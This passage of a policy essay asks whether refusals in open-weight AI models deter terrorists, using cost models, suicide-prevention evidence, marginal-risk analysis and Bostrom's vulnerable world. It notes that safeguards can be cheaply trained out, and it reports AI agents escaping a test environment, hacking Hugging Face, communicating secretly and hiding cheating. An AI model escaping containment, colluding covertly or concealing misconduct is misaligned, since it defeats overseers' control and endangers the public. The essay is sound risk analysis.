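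Glazzard and colleagues argue mainly from history. They write that terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways to communicate, from newspapers to social media, but usually attack with whatever is cheap, easy and at hand. Politicians in the 2000s warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and of devastating cyberattacks, while actual terrorists turned to knives and vehicles. They add that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They also worry that exaggerating the threat leads governments to put money and attention into hypothetical attacks, leaving less for likelier ones.

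Hadley agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and easy to obtain, a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware should suit them very well. Glazzard and colleagues mention that using an AI service may leave evidence or alert the authorities, but a private model avoids this drawback because no company sees the user's questions.

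This is a good argument that terrorists will use stripped models, at least the smaller ones that run on an ordinary computer, but a weaker argument that the models will make attacks much worse. The criteria come from two frameworks for explaining which technologies appeal to terrorists, and Glazzard and colleagues note that nobody has tested either against evidence. Even if the frameworks are right, a tool that meets most of the criteria, such as a knife, need not be powerful.

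Hadley's second argument is that a model could help an attacker without revealing anything secret. Over a long conversation, it might correct a mistake, help justify the choice of a target, or encourage someone who was having doubts. Each might matter little alone, but they could add up, especially for a person who is radicalising without a group around them. He thinks the search-engine objection relies on a mistaken picture in which one decisive answer turns a harmless person into a dangerous one.

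In support, he cites his organisation's record of more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which an AI system served as an operational assistant. The record shows that attackers use these tools, but not how many of the attacks would have failed or never happened without them. Its totals also don't separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots. Glazzard and colleagues would probably add that radicalisation is a complex social process that technology can assist but rarely causes.

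Other analysts are closer to Glazzard on the size of the effect but allow for Hadley's point about accumulation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the expected result as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, in an analysis of the Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to the more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning. They also say that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects over time.

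Most of this dispute concerns ordinary terrorism, where the attacker usually picks a method that needs little expertise and a model would add little. Human attackers who want to kill thousands are much rarer, so there are only a few comparable historical cases. In the biological programmes of Aum and al Qaeda, expertise was scarcer than money. A model that could reliably guide a beginner through practical work would supply some of that expertise, but we can't tell how much difference it would make from groups that had to rely on human experts.

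## Whether the cost of removal deters an attacker

Removing a model's refusals costs far less than a serious attack, which suggests that refusals won't stop anyone who has already decided to carry one out. With its premises written out, the argument is:

1. Some open-weight models are capable enough to help with a catastrophic attack.
2. An attacker can remove their refusals at a cost C.
3. C is small compared with E, the effort that any catastrophic attack takes.
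4. So refusals don't change a serious attacker's decision.

C and E both include money, skill, time and risk, but dollars make the comparison easier to follow.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises without another one about how much the model would help an attacker. An attacker has no reason to spend even $1 removing the safeguards from a model that wouldn't help.

### The break-even test

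Let s be the share of the effort that a stripped model would save. Removing the refusals pays if

C < sE

Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $200. If a plot would cost $500,000, about as much as the September 11 attacks, and the stripped model would save 1% of that, the attacker would save $5,000, or 25 times the cost of removal. Removal would still pay if the model saved only 0.05%, or $250. If a plot would cost $1,000 and the model would save 10%, the saving would be only $100, so removal wouldn't pay. But if someone has already published a stripped copy, the attacker can get it for almost nothing, and a $100 saving is enough to make it worth using.

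The saving, s, is relative to the attacker's best alternative, which may be the original model. It excludes any help the attacker could get from the original by lying about the purpose of a request. The saving can be negative if the stripped model produces false information and the attacker wastes weeks on it.

E is what the attack would cost without the stripped model. If a future model cut the cost of an attack from $500,000 to $1,000, the attacker would compare C with the $499,000 saved, not with the remaining $1,000.

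A model could also make an attack more likely to succeed, which would have mattered more to Aum Shinrikyo than saving money. The same test covers this. Someone who spends E on a plot with a chance p of success must value success at E/p or more, or the plot wouldn't be worth the expense. If a model raises the chance by a fraction r, from p to p(1 + r), the gain is worth at least

rp × E/p = rE

If a model raises a $500,000 plot's chance of success from 2% to 2.2%, a relative increase of r = 10%, it is worth at least $50,000 to the attacker. Few fanatics weigh costs and chances like an investor, but someone who wants success at any price has even more reason to spend $200 on removing the safeguards.

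The test also implies that refusals deter an attacker who weighs costs against benefits only when the model's help is worth less than C, which is $200 here. Even then, the attacker may still carry out the attack without the model. The person with the $1,000 plot would do so unless they couldn't afford the extra $100.

### How far behind open models are

Closed models are still better than open-weight ones. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the top eight models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard are all closed and that open models are a few months behind. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* estimates the lag at about three months. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's September estimate of just over four months. Older estimates are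 as long as a year.

A lag of this length delays an attacker but doesn't stop one. Bin Laden approved the September 11 plan more than two years before the attacks, and a group that patient could begin with one model and switch to a better one partway through.

It is less certain that any model, open or closed, is capable enough for the argument to hold. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If open-weight models lag by four to twelve months, ones of similar ability would appear between June 2026 and February 2027. But failing to rule out a danger does not demonstrate it, and state programmes have resources that a human rogue lacks.

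Anthropic made a stronger claim in a September 2026 report, arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many such views are sincere, but that commercial considerations are a major factor.

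*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warns against taking this as evidence of safety. It is weak evidence, because people who would attempt such misuse are rare and the most capable open models are new. A couple of years without it would be likely even if the danger had grown considerably.

### Raising the price

Developers could try to deter attackers by raising C. In the $500,000 plot, C would have to exceed $5,000 if the model saves the attacker 1% of the effort, and $50,000 if it saves 10%. The defences that developers add after pretraining leave C far below either figure. Filtering the training data lowers s instead, because it makes the model less useful to an attacker even after the safeguards are removed.

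Sharing makes defence harder, because a defence has to discourage everyone who might remove the model's safeguards and publish the result. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A defence that makes each person ten times less likely to do it lowers this only to 63%, while one that makes them a hundred times less likely lowers it to about 10%. The numbers are invented and the calculation treats people's decisions as independent, but it shows how a moderate increase in difficulty can achieve very little even when a large one would achieve a lot.

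The price in dollars may also be the wrong thing to compare. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker may have plenty of one and little of another, as Aum did.

An attacker needs few resources to download a small model with its safeguards already removed, but using one of the largest such models requires either infrastructure and technical skill or a hosted service. A secretive group could easily worry more about being exposed through such a service than about the fee, though recruiting a human expert also risks exposure.

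### Small obstacles

The break-even test assumes people calculate, and many don't. The classic evidence that a small obstacle can change a serious decision comes from research on suicide. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Over the same years, household gas gradually lost its carbon monoxide. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963, or about 2,300 deaths, and for almost none by 1975.

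Deaths by all other methods rose by fewer than 300. If everyone had turned to another method, the total number of suicides would have stayed about the same. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

Suicide rates rose in Scotland and the Netherlands when their gas became less toxic, which seemed not to fit the English result. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew examined whether this rise had hidden a similar effect. They think the English result has implications for crime because it shows that removing an opportunity can prevent even a deeply motivated act.

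A refusal might work the same way on someone in a crisis who asks a chatbot for help with an attack and would never look for a stripped model. However, the change to the gas supply removed a method everywhere at once, whereas a refusal blocks only one model, and stripped copies can still be downloaded. Mass attacks also take months to prepare, so anyone who would give up because removing the safeguards takes an afternoon would probably give up later anyway, when the plan required a laboratory.

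In *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), the blogger Scott Alexander describes using a free online service in a café to get around China's internet censorship. He thinks the censors can accept this because a little inconvenience is enough to discourage casual exploration, and the people who persist already distrust the government. His other example is an $800 television with a $200 rebate. Many buyers give up the $200 to avoid filling in a form, although by the break-even test they should all send it in.

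Most of Alexander's evidence is anecdotal, and he knows of no theory that explains all his examples. But they suggest that refusals might help most before anyone becomes a serious attacker. A refusal may end a curious person's interest when an encouraging answer would have led to another question. If so, refusals could reduce the number of serious attackers even though they don't stop the ones who remain. This is the best argument for refusals in open-weight models, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The effect also depends on people encountering refusals, and some software already comes with an uncensored model as its default.

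### One more step

Removing the safeguards also adds a step that can fail. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Adding removal as an eleventh step that works 95% of the time reduces this to 10.2%.

A little help from the model more than makes up for this. If it raises the chance of success at each of the other ten steps from 80% to 82%, the plan succeeds 13.7% of the time without the extra step and 13.1% with it. The attacker breaks even if the model adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success at each of those ten steps.

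The calculation also leaves out retries. An attacker can usually tell within minutes that a model still refuses, and can download another. If three independent tries each have a 95% chance of success, all three fail about once in 8,000 cases. Failed steps in the physical part of an attack are much harder to repeat, because they use up materials and may attract attention.

### Marginal risk

Another objection is that a stripped model may offer nothing new. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that researchers should assess marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology such as web search already create. They propose six steps for anyone assessing a kind of misuse:

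1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete, including the 2023 hackathon study. Information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and two early studies they cited found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet.

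Marginal risk varies by type of misuse. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for finding software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new tools too. But they judged it considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people, because people with no special skill could make them on a phone or laptop, the images had already harmed victims, and good defences were hard to find.

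The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Those agents weren't open-weight models, but open-weight models may have similar abilities a few months later.

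Refusals can change a calculating attacker's choice only in the narrow range where the stripped model is worth something to the attacker but less than C. If marginal risk is low because the model adds nothing to what a search engine provides, s is close to zero and removal isn't worth even a small cost, but then the refusals weren't protecting anyone. If the model adds a lot, s is large and removal is worthwhile.

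The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can also add up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, together they would multiply it by 2.6.

### Defenders with the same models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including an attacker's intended victims. Hugging Face defended itself with open models when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, according to a technology executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Defenders may also need a model with its safeguards removed, since an ordinary one might refuse to describe the attack they are preparing for.

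Zhang doubts that equal access makes attackers and defenders evenly matched. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them, and defenders hesitate to hand important systems to AI tools that still make mistakes. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. Kapoor and colleagues instead expected automation to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can see far more of what happens inside their own systems.

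How quickly people can act on a model's advice probably matters more than who has the model. A company can repair a software flaw within days of finding it, but protecting a population from a new disease takes laboratories, factories and trials, and even a capable model can't do all of that on a computer. Companies that make DNA to order could use AI to spot dangerous orders, but some don't screen orders at all. Equal access to models is therefore a better response to cyberattacks than to biological attacks.

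None of this changes C. Good defences make attacks less likely to succeed, whether or not the attacker used a stripped model. This gives them an advantage over refusals, which a determined attacker can remove.

### Worlds that one rogue could devastate

Refusals that stop most attackers would be very useful if each attack did limited damage, but much less useful if a single success could be catastrophic. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial and some are mixed blessings, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

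His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to use it make devastation extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

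The easier an attack is, the less damage each one has to do for the world to be vulnerable. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 worldwide. The threat of punishment wouldn't stop them, even if they were certain to get caught.

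Reducing the number of attackers lowers the risk surprisingly little. Suppose 1,000 people are willing and able to attack, and the number needed to cause devastation is unknown but lies between 1 and 1,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the group to 500 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of log₁₀(2)/3, or about 10%. If the group size and the upper limit are both a million, halving the group removes only about 5% of the risk. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% to 10%.

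Refusals that stopped nine out of ten rogues would likewise remove a third of the risk in the narrower range and a sixth in the wider one. That reduction is worth having, but most of the risk would remain. And refusals that cost $200 or less to remove will probably stop far fewer than nine out of ten people who are willing to die for their goal.

Even if developers fully solved alignment, so that every AI system they released did what they intended, including refusing to help with mass harm, a human rogue could still download an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it at little cost. Aligned AI therefore doesn't by itself stop rogues from using AI to cause mass harm, though it could help in other ways, such as by finding defences. Protection against a rogue with a stripped model would have to come from something the rogue can't alter, such as control over materials.

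Bostrom thinks only much stronger preventive policing could deal with Type-1 vulnerabilities in general, and he describes surveillance in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. He doesn't weigh the drawbacks, which would be enormous. Such a system could become a tool of tyranny, and it might also radicalise people, enlarging the group it was supposed to stop.

This depends on whether the world is vulnerable. Bostrom leaves that open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. Past biological weapons programmes failed despite large budgets, so causing mass death with such weapons has not been easy so far. A model with its safeguards removed would create a Type-1 vulnerability only if it removed most of the remaining difficulty, and no published evidence shows that current open-weight models do.

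### Human and AI rogues

If a model's safeguards are cheap to remove, human rogues can get its help. How much harm they then do depends on how many of them there are, how capable they are and how likely others are to stop them. An AI rogue is an AI system that pursues its own goals against the people who are supposed to control it. Even if aligned AI doesn't disarm human rogues, it doesn't follow that they are as dangerous as AI rogues, or that preventing AI rogues achieves little.

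A human attacker with a model stripped of its safeguards still has to do the physical work, keep the plan secret and avoid mistakes. The attacker's model is also some months behind the best ones, which governments and companies can use to defend themselves. A rogue AI might be one of the best models. It could run many copies of itself, work without rest and coordinate large operations. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the agents in the Hugging Face incident secretly communicated through message boards and covered up their cheating.

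The two threats also differ in how much warning they would give, as Alexander discusses in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). Human criminals vary in skill and patience, so the careless ones will probably cause smaller disasters first. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would have good reason to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

In some respects, rogue humans are a more serious concern than rogue AI, because they certainly exist, while an AI takeover is still a prediction. Humans also have bodies, bank accounts and legal identities, which an AI would have to obtain or do without. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay doubts that the Hugging Face agents acted on their own, but adds that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage if the wrong people use it.

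The two threats can also combine. Training that removes a model's refusals might remove other restraints, so a person who only wanted answers the model would refuse to give could end up with an agent that nobody controls.

### Views on release

If refusals don't deter serious attackers, developers seem to have a good reason not to publish the weights of models that could help them. Two writers who take this danger seriously have still argued against campaigning for a ban.

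In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping those models closed behind good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He put the death toll of COVID at about 30 million and thought release would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some pandemics much worse than COVID. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent.

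Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of releasing these models probably outweigh the harms. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of 8 billion people. Release would have to reduce expected deaths by only one part in 16,000 to outweigh 100,000 deaths.

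The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks a takeover is. Someone who expects takeover deaths equal to 1% of humanity would need release to reduce them by one part in 800 to justify it. The benefit is also hard to establish. Critics of Greenblatt's argument say that safety researchers mostly use small open models and have barely used the largest ones. If so, releasing the largest models would contribute little to safety research while adding much of the danger.

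Greenblatt doesn't campaign for the release of open-weight models, because it would cause many deaths for an uncertain gain, but he thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against it either. He wants companies that release these models to test them seriously, leave virology out of the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. He would probably oppose releasing models that could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up the development of new bioweapons.

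Alexander is neutral about open weights. He wrote a month after Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. He doubts that open release can last, but he expects a ban to fail if people push for one before anything has gone wrong. He values the independence that open models give their users, and thinks opponents should save their political influence for dangers that will come without warning.

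His case relies on governments acting after the first serious damage, which would probably come from hacking and cost some billions of dollars. He also finds it reassuring that most bioterrorists are incompetent, since the median death toll of the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a panic and a ban after the first few deaths.

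Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress fast, so AI might go from doubling the effectiveness of attempts to multiplying it by a thousand before anyone attempts an attack. If serious attempts come once every five years on average and that progress takes two years, the chance of no attempt in that time is e^(−2/5), or about 67%. Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. That is plausible, but a wave of hacking might lead to laws about computer security without restricting AI's biological abilities.

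A ban after the first disaster wouldn't recall the models already in circulation, so waiting for such a warning is safe only if those models can't cause a catastrophe.
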